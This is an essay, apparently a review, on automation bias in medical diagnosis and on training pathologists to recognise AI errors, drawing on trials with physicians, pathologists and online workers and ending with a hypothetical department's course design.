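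The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the 92 radiologists were divided evenly among the seven groups in the two parts, each group had about 13 people, who together made about 105 decisions with a wrong suggestion available. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is then about 12 percentage points, even if those decisions are treated as independent. The experiment could easily have missed the effect of a warning that raised correct decisions from 28% to 38%.

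Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also searched the data for patterns in how radiologists reached right and wrong answers, and some of these look like effects of the videos. For example, radiologists sometimes consulted a correct suggestion but chose a milder category. In 96% of these decisions, the radiologist had not seen the video about AI's promise. With seven equal groups, chance alone would give about 86%, and the habits of a few people could explain the rest, so this is weak evidence that optimism stops people from rejecting good advice. The time radiologists spent may be a better clue. They averaged 89 seconds when they consulted a wrong suggestion and still gave the right answer, compared with 79 seconds overall. They may have caught the errors by checking more thoroughly, though harder images also take longer.

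### Courses on using AI

A proper course might work better than a short video. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

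The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the investigators deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps it proposed.

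The group with unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the vignettes contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, the adjusted difference on the vignettes with errors was about 28 points.

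These physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate it critically, and AI errors still lowered their performance by 14 points. A department can conclude that such a course is not enough protection by itself. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. Physicians without the course might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

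The 14 points are also an imperfect measure of how far physicians followed bad advice. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, a larger gap in scores indicates stronger automation bias. But the control group had sound advice on all six vignettes, while the other group had it on only three. Suppose physicians score 75% on a vignette without advice and 85% with sound advice. Those who recognised and ignored all three planted errors would average 80%, five points below the control group, without any automation bias. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from missing good advice.

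The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI. About 70% did in both groups, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors planted in half of the vignettes did not noticeably discourage them. They may not have noticed the errors, or they may have noticed one and kept using the AI because the next recommendation looked good.

For anyone planning to teach failure modes, the most important detail is that the investigators wrote the errors. Knowing which kinds of case ChatGPT-4o usually gets wrong would therefore have helped the physicians only if the planted errors happened to resemble its real ones. Their main protection was to check each recommendation against the case. The trial did not test the additional protection a pathologist gains from learning, for example, that a particular model misses cancer in crushed tissue.

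*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) interprets recent randomised evidence more optimistically, as suggesting that physicians may benefit more from language models after AI-literacy training. A trial can support that claim only if it compares trained physicians with untrained ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, for example, cannot test the claim because all 60 of its physicians had training.

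The evidence on teaching medical students has the same gap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a case to work through with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Students apparently noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds but could not tell whether it had made them more accurate.

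Again, there was no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so the lecture may have prevented many bad changes or none. The before-and-after ranking is still worth copying, because a department could use it for a few slides at the end of a lecture and learn more than it would from a feedback form.

### What pathologists want to know about a model

General courses also leave out much of what pathologists say they need. For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions on prostate biopsies. The pathologists wanted to know about the model as a whole before they used it, not just why it had reached a particular answer. They asked about its known strengths and limitations, its point of view and what its developers had designed it to do best.

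They compared this to knowing a colleague. A pathologist who asks for a second opinion usually knows whether the colleague grades strictly or leniently, and whose standards the colleague follows. The equivalent for a model is knowing whether it tends to grade high or low and which specialists labelled its training slides. The information available to the model also matters. If it cannot use the patient's history, a pathologist who knows that history has reason to give her own opinion more weight.

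*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how hard it was for the group to then turn these requests into teaching material for a real model. They started with the usual performance figures, but pathologists could not turn them into decisions. Suppose a pathologist learns that a model agrees with specialists on 75 slides in 100. The model grades a biopsy as grade group 1, but she would call it grade group 2. She can't use that figure to decide whether to change her grade, because she doesn't know how often she is right herself on biopsies like this one. It would help her much more to learn that specialists had sided with the model in, say, 70 of the last 100 such disagreements.

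In an earlier comparison by Google's engineers, one of the model's clearest advantages over general pathologists was in separating grade group 1 from grade group 2. Pathologists tended to grade some of the milder cancers too high. The team turned this into a rule that pathologists who are unsure between the two groups should carefully consider an AI suggestion of grade group 1, because they may be about to overgrade.

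The slides also prepared pathologists for errors that no human would make. For example, the model might draw a line through a single gland and mark one half as cancer and the other as normal, which makes no biological sense. The team explained that the model had learned to associate visual patterns with diagnoses, not to understand biology, and found that one or two concrete examples were important for explaining this. They did this partly so that a bizarre mistake would not make pathologists lose trust in a good model. Teaching pathologists about AI errors can therefore raise trust as well as lower it, and a department should decide which it wants for each error on its list.

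### One rule that half of them mentioned

In a trial by Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020), *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, 20 general pathologists studied the slides before starting and received a short summary in each of the eight weeks in which they read cases. Each pathologist graded 240 prostate biopsies both with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, and switched between the two after every ten cases. Their agreement with specialists in urological pathology was 69.7% without the AI and 75.3% with it.

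That gain of 5.6 percentage points is the effect of the AI on pathologists who had all seen the slides, so it does not show what the slides contributed. The slides may even have made the AI look less useful, because the pathologists had also seen them before their unaided readings. A pathologist who learns that people overgrade mild cancers can correct for it without the AI. What stood out to one participant was "I should try not to overdiagnose 3+4", which is the Gleason notation for grade group 2.

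If the rule had caused much of the gain, the gain should have been largest among biopsies that were really grade group 1, since the rule protects those from overgrading. Agreement on these rose 6.2 points, from 72.3% to 78.5%, barely more than the 5.6-point rise for all biopsies. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate difference, but there is no sign of a large one.

After the trial, Cai and colleagues asked the participants what they remembered from the slides and how they had used it. Of the 17 who completed the survey, nine brought up the rule and eight did not. Those who brought it up had done better with the AI:

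| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine who mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The difference between 78% and 72% was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the difference between 71% and 69% was not. The two gains differ by only four points, and Cai and colleagues do not report a test of that difference. With 17 people it could easily be chance, so these results do not establish that remembering the rule made the AI more useful.

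The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. The survey came after the eight weeks of reading, so pathologists who had applied the rule successfully had more reason to mention it. Careful people may also be better both at remembering instructions and at using software. Pathologists who did not mention the rule may still have remembered it, since the survey asked what was memorable and did not test recall. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they made the comparison afterwards and cannot draw a causal conclusion from it. They could have gathered better evidence of causation by checking whether the nine pathologists' advantage was concentrated in cases where the reader leaned towards grade group 2 and the AI assigned grade group 1. An advantage spread evenly over all biopsies would suggest that the nine were better readers in general, rather than that the rule helped them.

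Participants' accounts give some evidence that the rule mattered. Several said they reconsidered a diagnosis because the AI had assigned grade group 1 when they were thinking of grade group 2, and many named the rule as the most valuable part of the slides. These accounts are believable evidence of how participants made decisions, but people can sincerely report using a rule that changed few of their answers.

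However, the rule covers when to follow the AI, not when to override it. Such a rule may well be the most valuable thing to teach about a good model, because it could produce helpful switches, and missed opportunities for these far outnumbered harmful switches in the lung trial. But an override rule might not work equally well. Google's rule applies when the pathologist is already unsure and half inclined to agree with the AI, whereas a rule about crushed tissue may require her to question an answer that looks right to her, on a slide where she had no doubts.

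Other parts of the slides seem mainly to have raised trust. Some participants said they would have been more willing to ignore the model if they had not known how well it agreed with specialists. One found it helpful to know in advance that the model sometimes mistakenly highlights artefacts (damage or defects on the tissue slide), the kind of error a course on failure modes would cover. But the paper does not report how often pathologists rejected wrong grades, so it is unclear whether this knowledge prevented any harmful switches.

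Pathologists' growing confidence in an AI does not show that they can recognise its errors. In the British evaluation of Paige's software, Browning and colleagues found that 75% of surveyed pathologists were confident in the Gleason score by the end, and all of them said they would use the AI in all or most of their practice. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in the subject. Partway through the evaluation, agreement between the AI and the pathologists on the grade group was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.5 at one hospital and 0.4 at another, similar to the agreement between general pathologists. A department cannot tell from the survey whether its staff will recognise the wrong grades among such disagreements.

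The trial suggests that pathologists may not remember what they are told. Eight of the 17 did not mention the most important sentence in the slides, despite weekly reminders. One thought they should have reread the material after a couple of weeks with the tool. Another found it hard to absorb without seeing how the tool worked in practice, which supports letting pathologists practise on cases. Some kept the summary bookmarked in their browser. Cai and colleagues suggest building the reminders into the daily workflow, so that pathologists see them when they need them.

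### A warning on each case

A reminder given at the moment of decision does not rely on the physician's memory. Qazi and colleagues tested one in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), which randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups. All of them again had training beforehand. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder, it lasted at least ten hours and included hands-on practice. Both groups worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

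One group of physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two kinds of warning. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both derived from the average of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

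This trial is the best evidence so far that telling clinicians about possible AI errors can improve their work. Clinicians were randomly assigned to groups, and both groups received the same flawed advice, so the comparison avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the first trial. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the interval runs from almost nothing to a large improvement. The two trials also used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things, so we cannot conclude that the warnings recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

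The trial does not show which warning worked. Meyer and colleagues found no benefit from an accuracy rate, though the AI they tested never erred, and physicians cannot use an overall rate to identify which three of six recommendations are wrong. The traffic light can flag individual errors, so it probably produced most of the effect. If so, the trial is more relevant to error detection than to teaching. The physicians did not need to understand ChatGPT's weaknesses, because three other models were checking its answers.

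How well this would carry over to a pathology laboratory depends on how accurate the warning light is, and errors were probably easier to detect in the trial than they would be in practice. The investigators inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so the three other models were unlikely to make the same mistakes. Models are more likely to share real errors. If three prostate models were all trained on few examples of a rare cancer variant, all three may classify it as benign, and the pathologist will see a green light even though the models have missed a cancer.

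False alarms would also be more common. Half the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so a physician who saw a red light had good reason to doubt the advice. In the lung trial, by contrast, the model was usually right even when its confidence was low. An average score over all six vignettes cannot show whether physicians who saw the warnings rejected some good advice.

A warning light also helps only if the reader heeds it. In the larynx experiment, two less experienced pathologists accepted the model's milder diagnoses of carcinomas despite low confidence scores and a tutorial. The traffic light may have been harder to ignore than a percentage beside a diagnosis, or the physicians in Pakistan may have been more alert to errors after their training. Researchers could test this in a trial by showing the same light to trained and untrained readers.

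## Whether practising on AI errors works better than being told about them

A department can also have pathologists practise by diagnosing cases with the AI, including some it gets wrong, and finding out after each one whether they and the AI were right. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias and found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the related habit of monitoring an automated system too little. But training might still reduce automation bias, and experiments, some of which Manzey helped to run, suggest that it does. Nearly all the evidence comes from students and online workers doing tasks very different from pathology, so it matters how closely each task resembles reading slides.

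### Instructions about automation errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and an automated aid told them when to press a button. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students could have caught all 12 errors by checking the map and gauges, which they knew were always accurate.

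All the students heard that the aid could fail. Skitka told some that they could check its instructions and others that they had to. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. This group followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those told they could check and 3.3 for those told they had to. None of the training reduced omission errors. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which made no difference. Unlike the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the word was the same for right and wrong instructions, so it didn't show which ones needed checking.

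A few minutes of explanation therefore reduced commission errors by about a third, a better result than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion might suggest. But the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though they only had to glance at a gauge to check them. Pathologists have to examine the tissue again, which takes longer and may not settle the question, so the same explanation would probably help them less.

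Knowing that an aid makes mistakes is not enough to keep people from following its wrong instructions. In another of Skitka's experiments, students overestimated the aid's error rate, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions.

### Meeting failures in a simulator

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, directly compared practising on an aid's errors with being warned about them. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repairs. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

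Bahner and colleagues warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid made no mistakes in training.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% (two of 11) of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The latter group had also been checking more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

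The advantage did not last. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The first group had presumably discovered the earlier miss when the readings went out of range, and they learned about as much from that one failure as the others had from two in training. In a pathology department, the equivalent failure would be a missed cancer, which the pathologist might not hear about for years, if ever.

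At the end of the test, the aid named the wrong fault. About three-quarters of the students ordered the repair it suggested, and those who had seen the aid miss faults during training did so about as often as the rest. Those students had learned to watch for faults the aid did not report, but not to doubt its diagnoses.

This result is weak on its own, because an experiment with 23 usable participants and one false diagnosis could have missed a reduction of 30 percentage points. But an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, with 24 participants, had a similar result. In that experiment, the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Participants who had experienced these false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

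It is unclear whether the extra checking prevented errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in the earlier experiment, or five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. Even if four of the five had received only a warning, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. The rate was much lower than the three-quarters in the later experiment, but training can't explain most of that gap. If the untrained half had erred as often as the students in the later experiment, about nine of them would have followed the wrong diagnosis, nearly twice the total for both groups. Perhaps the wrong diagnosis was easier to spot in the earlier experiment.

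Practice may protect pathologists only against the kind of error they practised on. If a course used only cancers that the AI had missed, they might become better at searching unflagged slides but still accept a false flag or an inflated grade just as readily. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover failures of every function an aid performs.

Some people also check and still go wrong. Of the students who followed the false diagnosis, four in five had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the rest had called up every one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that in such cases people may notice contradictory information and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. A pathologist who zooms in on a flagged gland might likewise see only what she expects. If she then learns that the gland was benign, she finds out that looking was not enough, which an instruction to check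 more carefully would not teach her.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues conclude that an aid's failures affect people's behaviour more than its good performance does. Seeing a few errors could therefore teach pathologists a lot, but seeing too many might lead them to reject good advice.

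Practice would probably help pathologists less than it helped the students in the simulator. The students were tested on the same day as the training, and they could tell from the readings that the aid was wrong, whereas a pathologist has no such reading to show whether a gland is malignant.

### Choosing examples and stating the rule

The spacecraft students learned that the aid could fail, but not in which kinds of cases. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people this with a few examples. They assume that people follow a habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure, and depart from it only when a case resembles an example they have studied. Their program selects examples that each represent a neighbourhood of similar cases. At each step, it adds the example and neighbourhood size that would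 most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI. In the version used in the experiment, all cases in a neighbourhood must call for the same choice about whether to use the AI.

If people learned exactly as assumed, this method would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction in errors possible with the best set of examples. Real learners did not learn exactly as assumed. Online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The main teaching group worked through nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two related passages that called for opposite choices, and wrote down a rule.

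On the 15 test questions, the 50 workers in this group scored 58.2 out of 100 on average, and 50 workers without teaching scored 57.6. The comparison slightly favoured the untaught workers, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 taught workers had written the right kind of rule, for example that the AI was bad at questions on a particular topic. Others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. The 25 with the right rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. As with the pathologists who remembered Google's rule, the workers who wrote the right rules may have been better at the task anyway, so the nine-point gap does not show how much the rules helped. Even the workers with the right rules often used the AI on topics where it was wrong.

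The result is still a good reason to tell learners the pattern in an AI's errors. Half of the workers missed the pattern despite feedback and contrasting examples, even though this AI's errors were far more regular than those of any pathology model.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore developed a program that finds the rules and writes them out. The program, IntegrAI, needs to know three things about each past case: whether the AI was right, whether a person was right without it, and whether a person relied on it when it was available. A neural network arranges the cases so that similar ones lie close together. IntegrAI then searches for a region where people's present habit leads them astray, and calculates how much a new rule would help:

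gain = errors under the present habit − errors under the new rule

In the invented department described earlier, the model misdiagnoses 60 of 300 crushed slides, and the pathologists misdiagnose 30 when they work without it. If they accept all the model's answers on these slides, following a rule to prefer their own diagnosis would give them 30 more correct diagnoses. If they already ignore the model on crushed tissue, the rule would change nothing, and teaching it would waste their time.

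IntegrAI keeps a region if the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too large, and the same choice is best for enough of its cases. It then searches for the next region as if people followed the new rule.

A large language model receives captions of 15 cases inside each region and five outside it, and writes a description that distinguishes the two groups. IntegrAI then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In one example, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. IntegrAI then found a photograph of a busy city street at night outside the region, and the revised description specified a clear road.

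Each region then becomes a lesson. Learners judge one case with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, how accurate people and the AI each are in that region, and more cases from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on online workers, with 50 in each group. Some looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and others answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. Every group first saw a fact sheet about the AI, including its accuracy overall and on several kinds of case. The experiment therefore compared people who had only read about the AI's weaknesses with people who had also practised on them.

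| Help received | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI and fact sheet | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus practice without stated rules | 80.4% | Not tested |
| The same, plus lessons with rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus a recommendation beside cases covered by a rule, but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

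The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points over the fact sheet alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). This is the best evidence here that adding practice improves on written information about an AI alone.

It is less clear whether the rules mattered. People who practised with feedback but never saw a rule scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had only the fact sheet. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the insights from IntegrAI's regions may explain the benefit of the full lessons. But scores after practice with and without rules differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and a different program chose the examples for the practice without rules.

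The lessons did not help with the exam questions. GPT-3.5's explanations often stated that the answer was unclear, so people could already see when to be careful. People working alone were also 20 points less accurate than the AI on these questions, whereas on traffic lights the two were about equal. Pathologists could be in either position. In the lung trial, they were about 14 points less accurate than the model, so lessons about when to overrule it might not have helped much.

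### Notes beside the case

Telling people about an AI's errors as they meet them could be an easier alternative to practice. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short notes on 225 online workers, who spotted fake hotel reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The workers were told that their AI was 90% accurate, but its answers were simulated. Ten of the 30 cases came from two groups, and the AI was right on only 40% of one group and 20% of the other. For each of these ten cases, some workers saw a note that gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or named the classes it confused.

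Workers with the AI and the notes were more accurate than workers without any AI on the hotel reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. The comparison with workers who had the AI without notes matters more to a department that already uses an AI. Workers with the notes were not significantly more accurate overall than this group in any of the three tasks.

The notes worked best for two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. Workers who had the AI but not the notes did worse on these birds than workers without the AI, and the notes removed this harm. Once people knew to look for a difference between the two species, they could see it.

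In the hotel review task, the notes did not improve accuracy on the cases they described. Cabrera and colleagues think workers knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. Each review was either genuine or fake, so on the group where the AI was right 20% of the time, workers could have scored 80% by always choosing the opposite of its answer. A pathologist who can't read crushed tissue well herself would face a similar difficulty, which is another reason to pair each warning with advice on what to do.

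Even a note may take practice to use. On the hotel reviews, workers who saw notes started out about as accurate as those with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case. Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. They also caution that experts may respond differently from online workers.

### Why experience at work may hide the errors

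Even if practice on errors helps, pathologists may not learn a model's weaknesses simply by using it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

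The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the physicians rated it at 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. They had also given it to 89% of the first group and 56% of the second. With those treatment rates, a typical physician would have seen roughly the following results:

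| AI's label | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Untreated | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Less sensitive | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |

In both rows, about 70% of treated patients recovered, so the label made no difference. But a physician who counted all recoveries would have seen about 20 in the highly sensitive group and 15 in the other, and might have concluded that the AI was right. The first group had more recoveries only because the physician had treated more of its patients. It also had just three untreated patients, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. This may be why the physicians' rating of 69.5 was so close to the recovery rate with the drug, as if nobody recovered without it.

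A second experiment, with 118 physicians, shows that a shortage of untreated patients is not the whole explanation. This time the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, so they saw many untreated patients in the second group recover. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when both should have been 0. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people who often give a drug and often see patients recover come to credit the drug. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

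Nobody told the physicians that the AI might be wrong or asked them to test it, so the experiment is better evidence about unguided experience than about training. It also probably exaggerates how poorly pathologists would learn. The physicians knew nothing about the disease that could have made them doubt the labels, whereas pathologists know a great deal about tissue and can often see that an AI's answer is implausible.

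Pathologists' own choices can still hide AI errors in much the same way. Suppose an AI leaves 900 slides unflagged, and 20 of them contain a tiny cancer that only an extra stain would reveal. If a pathologist orders the stain on 5% of the unflagged slides, roughly at random, she will find about one of the 20. If she also orders it on most of the flagged slides, she will repeatedly see the AI's flags confirmed. She will reasonably conclude that the AI hardly ever misses a cancer, and may order even fewer stains on unflagged slides. To find the other 19, someone would have to stain slides that neither she nor the AI had found suspicious.

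A teacher knows the right answer to every classroom case, but students benefit from this only if the teacher goes through their mistakes with them. In the exercise by Hayden and colleagues, the medical students who had done worst on their own gained the most from the chatbot, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve. But students could not reliably tell when it had misled them. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led debriefing after such practice, though they have not tested whether this helps students handle the chatbot's next wrong answer.

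## Building, running and testing a course in one department

Suppose the hypothetical department that ranked its model's errors has 12 pathologists, who read 10,000 prostate slides a year. It is about to adopt a tool that flags suspected cancer and proposes a grade group. On the department's own slides, the tool is 96% accurate and the pathologists working alone are 90% accurate. No trial seems to have tested a course on AI errors with pathologists, so the department has to build one from parts, some better supported by evidence than others.

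In the table below, "trials" means that researchers compared people who took the step with people who did not. "Indirect evidence" means that some result is relevant to the step but does not isolate its effect, and "judgement" means that only reasoning supports the step.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record how each pathologist reads without AI | Judgement |
| Choose five or six failure modes | Indirect evidence; the number is judgement |
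| Write each one as a conditional rule | Indirect evidence |
| Assemble practice cases that include real AI errors | Trials outside medicine; the share of errors is judgement |
| Have learners commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's | Indirect evidence |
| Give feedback on every case | Trials outside medicine, always combined with practice |
| Test on unseen cases | Judgement |
| Schedule refreshers | Indirect evidence; the timing is judgement |

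### Unaided readings before the tool arrives

Before the tool enters daily use, all 12 pathologists read the same 100 archive slides without its help, because their unaided performance is hard to measure later. The tool analyses the same slides in the background. The organisers pick ten to 15 slides for each suspected failure mode and fill the remaining places with ordinary ones. Specialists settle the reference diagnoses, using extra stains where needed. At 95 seconds per case, the time pathologists took without AI in the lung trial, the reading takes each pathologist less than three hours.

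These readings show how accurate the pathologists are on crushed tissue, for example, and so whether they should prefer their own answer to the tool's on such slides. The readings also identify slides the course needs, both those that the tool got wrong and most pathologists got right and those where the reverse happened. The tool's error rate on each kind of slide has to come from larger test sets, because a dozen slides are too few to estimate it.

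A month later, everyone rereads 20 of the slides, again without AI. Some will change their diagnosis, which gives the department a rough background rate to compare with the harmful switches it counts later.

### Six rules

Each rule on the list should connect something the pathologist can see with the AI's answer and a next step. The rules below are examples, since a real list has to be based on the errors made by the tool in use.

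| What I see | What the AI shows | What I do next |
|---|---|---|
| Glands crushed into dark streaks | No flag | Zoom in on the streaks and order an extra stain if I can't read the nuclei |
| Pale, foamy glands with small, harmless-looking nuclei (a rare cancer variant) | No flag | Take no reassurance from the missing flag; order a stain |
| Small, shrunken glands, which can mimic cancer | Flag | Look for the outer layer of basal cells that benign glands keep and cancer loses; order a stain if I can't see it |
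| A loose fragment that doesn't look like prostate | Flag on the fragment | Find out whether the tissue is this patient's before diagnosing anything |
| A tumour unlike ordinary prostate cancer | Any answer | Diagnose it without the tool, which has no category for it |
| A cancer I can't place between grade groups 1 and 2 | Grade group 1 | Seriously consider grade group 1 |

The last rule, from Google, covers when pathologists should follow the AI. The others cover missed cancers, false flags and a missing category. This range matters because the students in Bahner and colleagues' simulator seemed to gain protection only against the type of failure they had practised on.

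Each rule also needs a number that starts from the pathologist's own first impression, which Cai and colleagues found more useful than an overall accuracy rate. In the invented department, the tool errs on 20% of slides with crushed tissue and the pathologists err on 10%. If their errors are independent, the tool is right in 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 31% of the disagreements. The card can then read, "On crushed tissue, when you and the tool disagree, you are right about seven times in ten." If the baseline readings contain enough disagreements, counting how often the pathologist was right is better than using the formula.

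Nobody has established how many rules a pathologist can keep in mind. Six may be too many, since about half of the pathologists in Google's survey did not mention even the most prominent one. A department that finds only three failure modes worth teaching should not add more.

### How many errors the practice set should contain

At the tool's true error rate of 4%, a random set of 60 slides would contain two or three errors, too few to practise five different rules for catching them. The organisers therefore have to add errors, and the more they add, the worse the set represents daily work. One reasonable compromise is this:

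| Kind of slide | Number | What the learner practises |
|---|---|---|
| Taught warning sign present, AI wrong | 15 | Noticing the failure and taking the next step |
| Same warning sign present, AI right | 15 | Checking instead of overriding on sight |
| AI right, most pathologists wrong at baseline | 12 | Accepting a correction |
| Ordinary slide, AI right | 18 | Working normally |

A quarter of the AI's answers in this set are wrong. A pathologist who took that for the tool's real error rate would misjudge ordinary disagreements. If her own accuracy is 90%, the earlier formula makes a tool with 75% accuracy right in 0.075/(0.075 + 0.225) = 25% of disagreements, so she would usually keep her own answer. The real tool is 96% accurate and is right in 0.096/(0.096 + 0.036) = 73% of them. A course could therefore teach all its rules successfully and still increase the number of wrong diagnoses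 in the department.

The organisers should therefore state the AI's true error rate, overall and for each warning sign, before the first slide and again at the end. The rates for each sign matter because the AI is wrong on half of the practice slides with a warning sign, but on only one in five of the archive slides with crushed tissue. Telling people may not be enough, though, as Manzey and colleagues concluded that an aid's failures influence people more than its successes do. A final sitting of 50 slides with only two errors would let the pathologists experience how rare the errors are and practise staying alert when almost every answer is right.

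A department is most likely to leave out the 12 slides on which the AI corrects the pathologists. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, Casu (2026), chief medical officer of a company that develops pathology software, recommends practice on cases in which the AI is demonstrably wrong, to train pathologists' sense of when to be sceptical. This is sensible, but practice on wrong answers alone would teach pathologists to reject the AI's advice, which they already did too often in the lung trial.

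All the errors should be ones the tool made. Practice, testing and refreshers will use about 35 of them in the first year, so the organisers have to divide the collection before the course starts and keep the test slides hidden from participants.

### Running the sessions

In each practice case, the viewer hides the AI's output until the learner has entered a diagnosis. The learner then sees the output, enters a final diagnosis and says what they would do next, such as sign the report, order a stain or ask a colleague. Immediate feedback gives the reference diagnosis, with a picture of the extra stain if that settled it, then the rule that applied and how many of the 12 pathologists got the slide right at baseline. Learning that seven colleagues missed the same cancer can be a relief, and it is also a good reason for giving weight to the AI's output on similar slides.

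Sixty slides take about four hours at four minutes each, including feedback, and are better split into three sittings. An experienced prostate pathologist should end each sitting with the kind of debriefing that Hayden and colleagues recommend, going through the cases that misled people.

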